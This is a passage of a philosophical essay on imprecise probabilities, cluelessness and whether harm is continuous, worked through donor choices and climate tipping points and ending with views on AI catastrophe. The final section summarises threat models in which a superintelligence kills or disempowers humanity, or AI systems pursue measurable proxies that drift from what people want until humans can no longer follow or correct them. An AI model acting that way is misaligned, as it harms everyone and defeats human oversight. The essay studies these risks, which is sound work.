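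Ignorance can sometimes justify a single probability rather than a set of them. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, retells Joyce's example of a coin with a black side and a grey side, drawn at random from an urn. For every coin with a given bias, the urn contains another with the opposite bias. The drawn coin's chance of landing grey could be almost anything, but the symmetry makes one-half the only reasonable credence that it will.

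Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, uses symmetry in the same way to separate two kinds of ignorance about the long run. Helping an old lady across the road changes who meets whom that day, and might lead to the birth of a dictator. But not helping her might do so too, in exactly parallel ways, so these possibilities cancel out in expectation. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and thinks it is harmless. In *complex cluelessness*, there are specific reasons to expect one act to have better long-run effects and specific reasons to expect the opposite, with no agreed way to weigh them. For example, preventing child deaths from malaria may raise or lower the future population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad.

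Evidence about a single threshold is often of this second kind. For example, recent progress may suggest that a research problem is nearly solved, while the history of similar problems suggests that it isn't, and these two considerations are not symmetrical.

### Eight billion lives against ten

Suppose a contribution could help prevent a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people. Across the probability functions in a donor's set, the chance that the contribution is decisive ranges from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in a million, so its expected benefit ranges from 0.8 to 8,000 lives. The same money could save 10 people for certain. Saving the 10 is better on functions where the chance is below 1 in 800 million and worse on functions where it is higher, so neither option is better on every function.

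What the donor should do depends on the decision rule. The table also shows what happens if the alternative saves 100 people.

| Decision rule | Lives that count for the contribution | Choice if the alternative saves 10 | Choice if the alternative saves 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit anything that no rival beats on every function | 0.8 to 8,000 | Either | Either |
| Use the worst function | 0.8 | Alternative | Alternative |
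| Use the midpoint of the chances | 4,000 | Contribution | Contribution |
| Use the midpoint on a logarithmic scale | 80 | Contribution | Alternative |

The first rule, called *maximality*, permits either option without treating the two as equally good. If one option would save 11 people instead of 10, someone who had thought the two equal would now choose it, but under maximality the donor may still choose either. Maximality can even permit an option that is best on none of the functions. If the donor splits the money between the two causes and loses 5% of it in fees, giving it all to one cause would have been better on every function, but which cause depends on the function. A stricter rule would require an option to be best on at least one function. Mogensen thinks this stricter rule has faults of its own, such as forbidding a common preference for bets with known odds, and considers maximality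 too plausible to rule out.

The second rule requires people to act as if the worst estimate were correct. Mogensen objects that such pessimism may be rational but surely isn't required, and that the rule can lead a person to pay to avoid free information.

Picking a representative function brings back the arbitrariness that the set was meant to avoid. Elga makes this point with a ticket that pays $100 if the next object is toothpaste. With a probability range from 10% to 80%, the midpoint rule values the ticket at exactly $45, which is as hard to justify as a probability of exactly 45%. In the table, one must also choose which midpoint to use, and the options differ by a factor of 50.

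Greaves looks for a rule that explains why complex cluelessness is so uncomfortable. If both options are permissible, the donor could choose as calmly as a shopper choosing between two identical tins. Greaves tentatively prefers to say that it is indeterminate which option is permissible, so the donor has to choose even though that question has no definite answer. But choosing a degree, having children or giving up caffeine can have the same structure, and most people make these decisions without paralysis. Greaves therefore leaves open whether imprecise credences are the real source of the discomfort.

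### The argument for sharp probabilities

Elga argues that no decision rule for imprecise credences is acceptable. Suppose your credence that it will rain tomorrow runs from 10% to 80%, and somebody offers you two bets, one right after the other. Bet A wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so nobody should refuse both. But bet A is worth taking only if the chance of rain is below 60%, and bet B only if it is above 40%. Your range includes chances above 60% and below 40%, so maximality lets you refuse each bet in turn and forgo the guaranteed $5.

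The same thing can happen to a donor. Suppose one project saves 25 people if a threshold is near and nobody if it is far, while another saves 25 people if it is far and nobody if it is near. The donor considers the projects one at a time, and each time can instead save 10 people for certain. If the donor's credence that the threshold is far ranges from 10% to 80%, maximality permits the safe alternative both times. Choosing it twice saves 20 people, although funding both projects would have saved 25 wherever the threshold was.

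Defenders of imprecise credences could require later choices to fit earlier ones, and Elga considers three ways to do this. Refusing bet A might narrow your credences so that you then want bet B, but refusing a bet is not evidence about the weather. You might instead form a plan to accept bet B, or a rule might allow you to refuse either bet but not both. But bet B has the same consequences whether or not you refused bet A, so Elga thinks someone who cares only about money has no reason to let that refusal affect the choice.

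Mogensen notes that a supporter of maximality can reply that a sequence of choices may be irrational even if every choice in it is rational. Moss (2014) goes further and argues in *Credal Dilemmas* that our intuitions about such sequences are evidence for imprecise credences. The donor can also avoid the problem by comparing whole plans instead of single grants. Maximality itself then forbids taking the safe alternative twice, because funding both projects is better under every probability function.

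Another objection, from Topey's *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, is that Joyce's account can lead to inconsistent beliefs when combined with the principle that people's present credences should match the ones they expect to have later.

Even if Elga is right that credences should be sharp, that doesn't tell the donor which credence to have. Elga allows that the same evidence may permit several sharp credences, so one donor might be required to make the contribution and an equally reasonable donor to save the ten. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023) keeps precise credences and treats cluelessness as fragility, meaning that further evidence could easily change the credence. A donor who gave equal credence to each factor of ten between 1 in 10 billion and 1 in a million would expect the contribution to save about 870 lives, with almost all of that coming from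 the top of the range. The estimate is fragile, which is a reason to look for more evidence if there is time, but it is well above 10.

### Where all the functions agree

Imprecise credences don't always produce a stalemate. Ord's minimum chance of being decisive is p/W, where p is the minimum probability of the less likely result and W is the largest possible gap. This minimum holds for every probability function in the set if each has a single peak and gives the less likely result a probability of at least p, even if the peaks differ in location and width.

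Suppose every probability function has one peak and gives success and failure each at least a 10% chance. If the gap between total contributions and the threshold can't exceed 10 million contributions, one more contribution has at least a 1 in 100 million chance of being decisive. With 8 billion lives at stake, that chance is worth at least 80 lives, so contributing is better than saving 10 lives under every function. If the gap could be as large as 80 million contributions, the guaranteed minimum falls to 10 lives, and at a billion it falls to 0.8. A donor whose range of probabilities starts at 1 in 10 billion is therefore in effect allowing for a gap of up to a billion contributions, and could narrow the range by finding a reason to rule out such large gaps.

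The minimum still holds when two functions are averaged. A mixture of two single-peaked functions may have two peaks, but the chance of being decisive under it is the average of the two original chances, so it can't be lower than both. Liron and Enoch's examples avoid this minimum only when the functions are so narrow that each one gives the underdog almost no chance.

Imprecision is a threat when some probability function in the set puts almost no density at the margin. If just one function gives the less likely result a 0.001% chance instead of 10%, the guaranteed minimum for a gap of up to 10 million contributions drops from 80 lives to 0.008. The same can happen if a function's density has a deep valley at the threshold, or if the gap has no limit.

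Uncertainty about whether the contribution helps or harms poses a different kind of threat. Suppose the probability functions range from one with a 1 in a billion chance that the contribution causes the catastrophe to one with a 1 in a million chance that it prevents it. The expected benefit then ranges from −8 to 8,000 lives, so on some functions the contribution is worse even than doing nothing.

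Higher stakes help with the first problem but not with the second. If the contribution can only help, and every probability function gives it at least a 1 in 10 billion chance of being decisive, it is better than saving 10 people on all of them once the catastrophe would kill more than 100 billion. Some people put the loss much higher because they count future generations. Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. At that rate, a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing extinction is worth at least a million lives. But a 1 in 10 billion chance of causing extinction is equally bad, so raising the stakes makes both ends of the range more extreme without settling whether the contribution does more good than harm.

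Mogensen's own argument is mainly about the sign. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which could save a young child's life for about $4,500, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on a treat for a sick child. Preventing malaria may affect population, the environment and the pace of innovation, and through them raise or lower the risk of extinction. Mogensen therefore thinks a reasonable set of probability functions will include one on which granting wishes does more good, in which case maximality permits either donation. The same reasoning applies to saving ten people for certain, the alternative in the worked example. At Bostrom's rate, a change of one part in 10^15 in the risk of extinction is worth as much as those ten lives, so the value of saving them may be uncertain too.

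Mogensen doubts that efforts to protect the long-term future directly, such as warning people about the dangers of AI or synthetic biology, escape this problem, because there is no good evidence that they achieve their ultimate aims. This point is weaker than the one about malaria. Even without evidence that a contribution works, every probability function could still assign it a small positive effect. For reason not to favor either option, some function must assign the contribution a harmful effect, or one too small to compete. For safety contributions, then, the argument depends more on the possibility of backfiring than on the small chance of success. Mogensen admits that nobody can prove how widely spread a rational person's credences must be. Though personally inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, Mogensen knows of no decision theory that supports them without understating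 the uncertainty.

### What experts' intervals can show

Climate scientists have given imprecise probabilities for real thresholds. For *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (2009), Kriegler, Hall and colleagues questioned 52 experts between October 2005 and April 2006, 43 of whom were willing to give probabilities. For three levels of warming up to the year 2200, the experts gave a lower and an upper probability that the warming would trigger each of five possible changes, including the loss of the Greenland ice sheet and the dieback of the Amazon rainforest.

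A third of the experts' intervals covered at least half the scale from 0 to 100%, and several reflected near ignorance. Kriegler and colleagues still derived useful lower bounds from them. They put the chance of triggering at least one of the five changes at no less than 16% if the world warms by 2 to 4°C from its level in 2000, and no less than 56% if it warms by more than 4°C. They focused on lower bounds partly because asking about an event can make it seem more likely, and an expert who doubted it could still set the lower end of the interval at zero. They also warned that the experts who volunteered may have been unusually worried about tipping points.

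These bounds are strong evidence that the risk isn't negligible, but they don't put a lower bound on the threshold density. Suppose an expert says a change has a 20% to 80% chance of happening under medium warming and a 30% to 90% chance under strong warming. The chance could be 80% in both cases, so that the extra warming adds nothing, or it could rise from 20% to 90%. The expert's lower bound rises by 10 percentage points, but the increase in the chance could be anything from 0 to 70 points. Anyone who wants to know the effect of one more tonne of emissions would have to ask experts about the increase directly.

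Later studies have produced single probabilities by making further assumptions. *Towards the incorporation of tipping elements in global climate risk management* uses a log-normal distribution for Greenland's threshold and a bell curve for the threshold of Arctic summer sea ice, but acknowledges that the true distributions are unknown. Replacing them with uniform distributions changed the estimated chances of crossing the thresholds. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* uses a model with 11,000 combinations of parameters and defines the tipping risk as the percentage of runs in which at least one of four parts of the climate system tips. That percentage is precise, but it depends on the ranges chosen for the parameters. Someone with imprecise credences could repeat the calculation with other ranges and keep all the resulting percentages.

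### Outcomes that cannot be ranked

Values, like probabilities, can be imprecise. Hedden imagines a torture machine on which each switch makes the pain slightly more intense but also changes it from throbbing to burning, or back again. Suppose a burning pain and a slightly stronger throbbing pain are on a par. Then no single switch makes the outcome worse, although all of them together turn almost no pain into agony.

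One principle that Hedden discusses permits flipping a switch here, because you can be certain that not flipping it won't lead to a better outcome. Hedden shows that a rival principle, Prospectism, can forbid it. Prospectism permits an act only if it has the highest expected value on at least one complete ranking that fills in the missing comparisons. Suppose n people have switches, and any number of the others from 0 to n − 1 is equally likely to flip theirs. Each intermediate outcome then has the same probability whether or not you flip yours, so these outcomes cancel out. The only difference is that flipping gives a 1/n chance of the worst outcome, while not flipping gives a 1/n chance of the best. On every complete ranking, flipping therefore lowers expected value by 1/n of the difference between the best and worst outcomes.

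That is the average effect again, and as with Kagan's fishing village, it depends on credence being spread evenly over the possible totals. If some totals are more likely than others, Prospectism may permit flipping, depending on how much the missing comparisons could vary. Parity therefore gives people with uneven or imprecise credences another way to escape the argument. In Hedden's case of infinitely many switches, however, it doesn't matter whether credences are sharp or imprecise, because the chance of changing the outcome is zero on every probability function.

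### Possibilities that nobody has listed

A set of probability functions can cover only possibilities that somebody has thought of. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent who knows that her beliefs leave out some relevant causal models but doesn't know which ones. If she knew which ones, she could move a little probability onto them.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who writes about altruism under deep uncertainty, has argued that people who care about all the consequences of their actions are in this position. They have thought of only some of the possible long-run effects, many of them only vaguely, so even the sign of the total effect may be indeterminate. For a single threshold, unawareness can also undermine the guaranteed minimum p/W, because an obstacle nobody has imagined could make the gap larger than any limit the donor would have set.

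One reply is that unimagined effects are as likely to be good as bad, like the unforeseeable effects of helping the old lady. This is convincing only if the known effects provide no clue about the unknown ones. For example, if several well-meant projects in a field have already had harmful side effects, a donor has some reason to expect more side effects like these, but no obvious way to say how many.

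*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* replies to DiGiovanni and his colleague Jesse Clifton by questioning where the set's boundary lies. Plausible probability functions shade gradually into implausible ones, so whether the most extreme function belongs to the set may depend on an arbitrary decision, and under maximality a single function can change the verdict. In the worked example, if the lowest chance in the set were 1 in 700 million instead of 1 in 10 billion, the contribution would save more than 11 expected lives on every function, and maximality would require it. This is a good reason to give outlying functions less weight, but doing so doesn't help if functions near the middle of the set already give expected values with different signs.

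Clifton, DiGiovanni and colleagues have also proposed *bracketing* as a way to act despite cluelessness. Roughly, people should set aside the effects they are clueless about and choose based on the rest. Suppose a donor can't tell whether a contribution would make the catastrophe more or less likely, but knows that the alternative would save ten particular people. Bracketing then favours the alternative, because the ten are the only people for whom the donor knows which option is better. If the contribution can only help, the result is less clear. On every probability function, the alternative is better for the ten and the contribution is better for everybody else, so the answer depends on which group the donor sets aside. It can also depend on how the donor groups the effects, since a group with a clear gain may become part of a larger group whose net effect is unclear.

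## Whether climate harm is continuous

An imprecise probability matters little to a decision if harm rises at about the same rate wherever the total ends up. In climate change, that depends on three links between an act and its harm: purchases cause emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming causes damage. The expected harm of one small purchase is roughly

**tonnes emitted per purchase × warming per tonne × damage per degree of warming.**

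Each factor is the slope of one of the three relations at the level the total finally reaches. If one of these relations has a large step, its slope could be almost zero at most levels and enormous at the step.

### From a purchase to emissions

The simplest case is fuel that people burn themselves. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong wrote about "joyguzzlers", who drive gas-guzzling cars for fun. A litre of petrol produces about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide and half a litre produces half as much, so emissions have no threshold. In *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, Hindriks describes a version in which the harm falls only if most of the joyguzzlers stop, but this threshold is an assumption about the effects of the carbon dioxide after it is emitted.

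Electricity looks different. Budolfson imagines a region with 250,000 customers who each use 25 units of power a year. When one of them turns off the lights at home, the local voltage changes by too little for power producers to measure, and the change in the meter reading is too small to affect the significant digits of the company's total. Budolfson concludes that the expected effect on the amount of power produced is essentially zero, and certainly closer to zero than to the average effect.

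Rounding doesn't support this conclusion. If the company rounds total demand to the nearest 1,000 units, a household that saves one unit has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of cutting output by 1,000, just like a customer of Kagan's butcher. The grid's physical buffer can't absorb the saving for long either. Power lines store almost no energy, so a surplus makes the generators spin slightly faster. Control equipment may not respond to one tiny deviation, but many together will make it cut output. A grid operator can't let a surplus keep growing, so the grid is unlike Richard's business, where unsold T-shirts fell apart every month.

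At some hours, turning off a lamp saves no fuel, because wind farms are already producing more than the grid can use or the only plant that could cut back is at its minimum output. The saving therefore depends on which power station would respond, but it would be wrong to assume that none ever does.

Other markets have thresholds too, but these are numerous and recur. A filling station, for example, orders another delivery whenever its tank runs low. Unsold petrol stays in the tank, so the next threshold is never more than one delivery's worth of sales away. Thousands of stations, depots and refineries work in a similar way.

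Budolfson's better example of a flat stretch comes from the American beef trade. Ranchers who lease government land tend to graze as many cattle as their permits allow, and the number of permits doesn't depend on demand. Slightly lower demand for beef therefore leaves those herds, and the methane they produce, unchanged. But these herds provide only part of the beef supply.

Lawford-Smith (2016) points out in *Difference-Making and Individuals' Climate-Related Obligations* that prices can also cancel some of a saving. A boycott may make a product cheap enough for people who previously couldn't afford it. If one driver buys 10 fewer litres of petrol and the lower price leads others to buy 4 more, total consumption falls by 6 litres. This applies to joyguzzlers as well as users of electricity, because somebody else may burn the petrol a joyguzzler doesn't buy. The price effect reduces d, the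 change in the final total, without creating a threshold. It reduces d to zero only in special cases, such as when a strict legal cap lets other companies use every emission permit that one company saves.

### From emissions to warming

The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, concluded in 2021 that warming is nearly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. Its best estimate is 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. At the best estimate, the about 2,390 billion tonnes that people emitted from 1850 to 2019 account for about 1.1 °C of warming, and one more tonne adds 0.45 trillionths of a degree.

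The line is nearly straight because several effects roughly cancel. Each additional tonne in the air traps a little less heat than the one before, because the gas already there absorbs much of the same radiation. But as emissions accumulate, land and sea remove a smaller share of each new tonne, and the deep ocean takes up less of the extra heat.

Nobody could detect the warming from one tonne of carbon dioxide. According to the IPCC, even the worldwide fall in emissions during the pandemic in 2020 had no detectable effect on temperature above natural variability. But there is no known range of emissions in which extra carbon dioxide stops causing warming, so an effect can be real even when it is too small to measure.

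The top of the IPCC's range is more than twice the bottom, but this uncertainty is about the slope of the line and applies equally to every tonne. Someone who knows only the range can therefore use an average to estimate a tonne's effect, without knowing how close the world is to any particular total. If harm instead depends on a single threshold, someone who misjudges where it lies can expect a large effect from a contribution that has almost none.

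There is little evidence that the same figure would hold if people began to remove more carbon dioxide than they emit. Ritchie, Steinert and colleagues (2026) write in *The implications of overshooting 1.5 °C on Earth system tipping elements* that many climate models still represent some feedbacks incompletely, such as the release of carbon from thawing permafrost. Large feedbacks of this kind could bend the line upwards.

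### From warming to damage

A *damage curve* gives the harm at each level of warming. Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* quotes the climate scientist Ed Hawkins, who said at the launch of the IPCC's report that the consequences would get worse "for every bit of warming". This means the curve rises, though not necessarily in a straight line. Economists often assume that damage grows with the square of warming.

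Suppose, for illustration, that warming of 1 °C costs 1% of world output each year, 2 °C costs 4% and 3 °C costs 9%. At 1.5 °C the average cost is 1.5% of output per degree, but the marginal cost is 3% per degree, so one more tonne does twice as much damage as the average tonne so far. If world output is $100 trillion a year, that tonne costs about $1.35 a year for as long as its warming lasts. A tonne emitted at 3 °C would cost about $2.70 a year.

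Uncertainty about warming slightly raises the expected damage from each tonne. If each tonne causes more warming than expected, the world will also be hotter, and each extra degree will do more damage. If damage rises with the square of warming, and warming per 1,000 billion tonnes is equally likely to be 0.27, 0.45 or 0.63 °C, the expected damage from one more tonne is about a tenth higher than if that warming were certain to be 0.45 °C.

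Much of this damage comes in steps when examined closely. For example, a flood either goes over a wall or doesn't. Lawford-Smith finds it implausible that every extra molecule makes the world worse, and thinks it more likely that there are thresholds "all the way down". Lawford-Smith gives the example of a weather disaster that becomes more harmful each time emissions rise by another tonne. Nobody knows where these steps are, so, as with the butcher's crates, adding 10 kilograms does a hundredth of the expected harm of adding a tonne.

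Lawford-Smith also claims that one person has a high probability of being a cause of some climate harm. Part of the argument uses Richard Tuck's view of voting. If 50 votes are enough to elect a candidate and 100 people vote for that candidate, each voter has, in a sense, a 1 in 2 chance of having cast a deciding vote. This may be a reasonable way to share out responsibility, but it isn't a probability of changing the result, because the candidate would have won without any one of those hundred votes. The argument from many small, unknown steps works without it. (Over a whole lifetime the expected harm may be substantial, as the philosopher John Nolt has argued for affluent people.)

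### Twelve large thresholds and their sum

Some steps would be very large. A *tipping element* is a part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, that may change drastically and often irreversibly once warming passes a critical level. The table gives estimates for six of the twelve elements that Ritchie and colleagues consider. The Atlantic overturning circulation is the system of currents that carries warm water north.

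| Tipping element | Central estimate of the threshold | Range | Years the change would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.2 °C | 1.0–1.5 °C | 10 |
| Land permafrost | 1.5 °C | 1.0–2.3 °C | 100–300 |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C | 0.8–3.0 °C | 1,000–15,000 |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C | 1.0–3.0 °C | 500–13,000 |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 °C | 2.0–6.0 °C | 50–200 |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0 °C | 1.4–8.0 °C | 15–300 |

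Even these wide ranges are disputed. Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues (2025), in *Status of Earth system tipping points*, raise the top of Greenland's range to 3.4 °C. They also think 1 °C may be too high for a safe limit for West Antarctica, and suggest 0.5 °C as a precaution. Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks* puts the likely threshold for the Atlantic circulation at about 2 °C, half the central estimate in the table. For the Amazon, Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies* gives a range of 1.5 to 2 °C, because deforestation makes the forest more vulnerable.

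Suppose each of the twelve thresholds is equally likely to lie anywhere in the range Ritchie and colleagues give for it. The expected number below a given level of warming is the sum of each threshold's probability of lying below that level, even if the thresholds are correlated.

| Warming | Expected number of thresholds crossed | Added by the last half degree |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 °C | 0.1 | – |
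| 1.5 °C | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 2.0 °C | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 2.5 °C | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| 3.0 °C | 7.6 | 1.8 |
| 3.5 °C | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| 4.0 °C | 9.1 | 0.6 |

Between 1 and 3 °C of warming, the expected number of tipped elements rises almost in a straight line, although each element either tips or doesn't. One more tonne of CO2 has about a 1 in 600 billion chance of pushing warming past one of the twelve thresholds. At 40 billion tonnes a year, the world would cross a threshold about every fifteen years on average.

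Ritchie and colleagues' own estimates are similar. They consider it about as likely as not that three elements will tip if warming stabilises at 1.5 °C and five at 2 °C, and they expect eight to tip at 3 °C. Other estimates rise less evenly. Axios' *Climate tipping points depend on net-zero targets* (2024) describes a European study in which the risk of triggering at least one tipping point grows with every tenth of a degree above 1.5 °C, and especially fast above 2 °C.

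Some of the twelve elements are also less like single switches than the calculation assumes. Reefs in different places respond differently, and Global Tipping Points describes their loss as "a process" in which each mass bleaching has been more extensive than the last. Armstrong McKay and colleagues think glaciers can tip regionally but probably not all together. They also have high confidence that Arctic summer sea ice, an early candidate for a tipping point, isn't one, because feedbacks slow the melting and the ice shrinks roughly in line with warming.

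Counting thresholds gives the loss of the reefs the same weight as the loss of an ice sheet, though the two are surely not equally bad. In *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021) weigh eight tipping points by their economic effects. In their main estimate, these raise the social cost of carbon, the monetary value of the damage from one more tonne, by about 25%. Gradual damage would then account for about four-fifths of the total. But they also find about a 10% chance that tipping points more than double the social cost, and in a later reply to critics they called their estimates a probable lower bound. A few large losses could therefore matter much more than the count of thresholds implies.

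### When one threshold would dominate

Suppose a further change would do fifty times as much harm as an average crossing in the table. If its threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 1.4 to 8 °C, the change roughly triples the expected harm of one more tonne between 1.4 and 3 °C, and the curve remains smooth. If scientists know that the threshold is close to 2.5 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, the expected harm of one more tonne is roughly fifty times as great at 2.5 °C as at 2 °C. So an enormous loss stops the curve from being smooth only if people also know fairly precisely where the threshold is.

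The most obvious candidate for a threshold in climate harm is a chain reaction among the tipping elements. For example, meltwater from Greenland could weaken the Atlantic circulation, which could shift tropical rain belts. Euronews (2026) reports scientists' warnings about a "hothouse" trajectory that would be much harder to reverse than to avoid. Ritchie and colleagues note that crossing only the lowest threshold might be enough to start a chain reaction, but they also report large uncertainty about how strongly the elements affect each other, and in some cases about whether one makes another more or less stable. It is therefore hard to tell how much warming would start a chain reaction, so the possibility raises expected harm over a wide range of warming instead of at one known temperature.

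There may be no exact threshold. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, point out that in some climate models the Atlantic circulation collapses in some runs but not in others with identical emissions. More emissions could therefore raise the probability of collapse gradually. This gradual rise would be a property of the climate system itself and not just a result of people's ignorance of it, although any collapse would still be sudden.

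Warming can also pass a threshold without causing the change if temperatures fall again soon enough. Ritchie and colleagues cite a theory on which doubling the excess warming cuts the time available to reverse it to a quarter. An element that could tolerate an excess of 0.1 °C for 100 years could tolerate 0.2 °C for only 25. For slow elements such as ice sheets, harm therefore depends on the timing of emissions as well as their total.

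### "Dangerous" interference as a line

The UN climate convention aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, which suggests a line between safe and dangerous levels. In a 2005 lecture, the climate scientist James Hansen argued that tipping points were essential to judging where the danger lies. According to Kopp and colleagues, he later told a state utilities regulator that "even the emissions from one Iowa coal plant" could push ice sheets past a tipping point.

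A rough calculation supports the word "could". A plant that emits 5 million tonnes a year for 50 years adds about 0.0001 °C of warming. If Greenland's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.8 and 3 °C, the plant has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of pushing warming past it, and the ice sheet would raise sea level by about 7 metres if it melted. That is a serious risk for one plant to impose. But the chance is the same whether warming is at 1.2 °C or 2.8 °C, so the calculation provides no reason to single out one level of warming as the line.

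There are better reasons for thinking in thresholds. A damage curve fitted to gradual changes can leave out irreversible losses and losses that trigger others. A shared limit also gives governments something definite to negotiate about. In laboratory games about tipping points, players cooperate more when they know where the threshold is.

Kopp and colleagues object that negotiators and the public confuse these agreed limits with physical ones. The Paris Agreement's 1.5 and 2 °C targets are policy benchmarks, and nobody has identified a temperature that separates the present, already dangerous climate from a catastrophic one. If people expect sudden disaster at 1.5 °C, they may give up once warming passes it, or stop trusting scientists when the disaster doesn't come. These effects are plausible, but Kopp and colleagues present them mainly as hypotheses to test. They cite an experiment in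 which reading about tipping points rather than gradual change made no significant difference to how controllable people thought climate change was.

For an individual, the confusion about targets matters more than the choice of words. Lawford-Smith argues that a person can't excuse an avoidable emission by saying the world will exceed 2 °C anyway, since 2 °C was only a rule of thumb for limiting harm. Given the ranges in the table, warming from 2 to 2.5 °C is expected to cross at least as many thresholds as warming from 1.5 to 2 °C.

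Only the link from carbon dioxide to warming is strictly continuous. Purchases change emissions in small, recurring steps, and warming causes damage in many steps of very different sizes. The *expected* harm is still close to continuous over the range of warming the world now faces, because nobody knows where the large steps are. Its slope, meaning the expected harm added by each increment of warming, is much less certain than its smoothness and depends mostly on how bad the largest losses would be.

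## Whether an AI catastrophe would be one event or a range of losses

Climate harm is the sum of many losses of different sizes, so its expected total rises fairly smoothly with warming. People who study AI risk disagree about whether AI harm would add up the same way. Some expect a single event that either ruins humanity's future or leaves it intact. Others expect losses that build up over years, or futures in which people survive but do far worse than they could have.

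Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) takes the single-event view and defines an *existential catastrophe* as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes Ord's explanation that such a catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history", so a combination of events that is merely bad in total doesn't qualify. But the definition isn't evidence about what AI will do, because if AI ruined the future through many small losses, people would only need a different name for the result.

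### One chance to get superintelligence right

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for the single-event view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Adler's review of the book explains the argument in terms of a gap between "before" and "after". Before the gap, AI is too weak to kill everyone, and engineers can still change its goals. After it, a superintelligence would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it, the first time.

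On this view, harm would stay low as AI became more capable and then jump to the maximum, so the small harms that AI does today are not the first part of a catastrophe. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet.

Critics often reply that developers will get many tries, because they can learn from each weaker model before building a stronger one. Yudkowsky answers in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that a large undertaking can allow only one try even when the many small steps within it allow several. France fought many separate battles in 1940, and German battalions crossed the border one after another. France still couldn't go back to 1929 and extend the Maginot Line, its chain of border forts, to cover the forest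 the Germans came through.

A system for correcting mistakes can also fail. NASA built its Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio. In 1982 an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact.

These examples are good evidence that a continuous process can go irretrievably wrong, but weaker evidence about how much developers can learn beforehand. *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that any lesson from weaker AIs rests on an untested theory of how minds change as they grow more capable. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay replies that many critics already accept that there is a first critical try, but disagree about how well lessons from safe experiments will carry over to it. That is a question of degree, and the essay doesn't settle it.

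There might also be no such moment. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith ties the idea of a first critical try to the first point, if there is one, at which AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. According to a review in Lawfare, the book's thesis depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

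### Losses that build up over years

Kasirzadeh calls the view above the *decisive* hypothesis and contrasts it with an *accumulative* one. On the accumulative hypothesis, AI causes a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor.

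Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance has eroded trust in government. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash the financial markets, riots follow, and governments busy with their own crises can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. An equally severe cyberattack on a healthier society might have caused only short-term disruption.

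One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, so a failure in one region can quickly spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This makes a worldwide collapse more plausible, but it doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent. Most countries recovered from the pandemic, and global connections helped them share vaccines.

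*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a loss of control that might involve no disaster. Machine learning is best at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and to persuade voters than to help them work out what is true. As AI systems take over more decisions, the measurable goals they pursue drift away from what people want. For a while people notice and correct the problem, but eventually the systems become too complex for them to follow. People may get richer throughout, and there may be no point at which most of them agree that things have gone wrong.

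In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues explain why this could happen even if no AI ever seeks power. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because governments and businesses need their work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy. If AI does the work instead, a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, who also have less money to influence what companies produce.

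Losses of human influence to AI come in degrees. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to afford food, land and energy because AI systems outbid them. Many outcomes are possible between these two, and a world in which people keep a third of their present influence is better than one in which they keep none.

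### Why a gradual process can still have a threshold

A process can unfold gradually without causing continuous harm, meaning harm that changes a little with every contribution. In Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, for example, the accumulation ends in critical thresholds and a triggering event. Kasirzadeh compares the final change to a glass shattering under increasing pressure.

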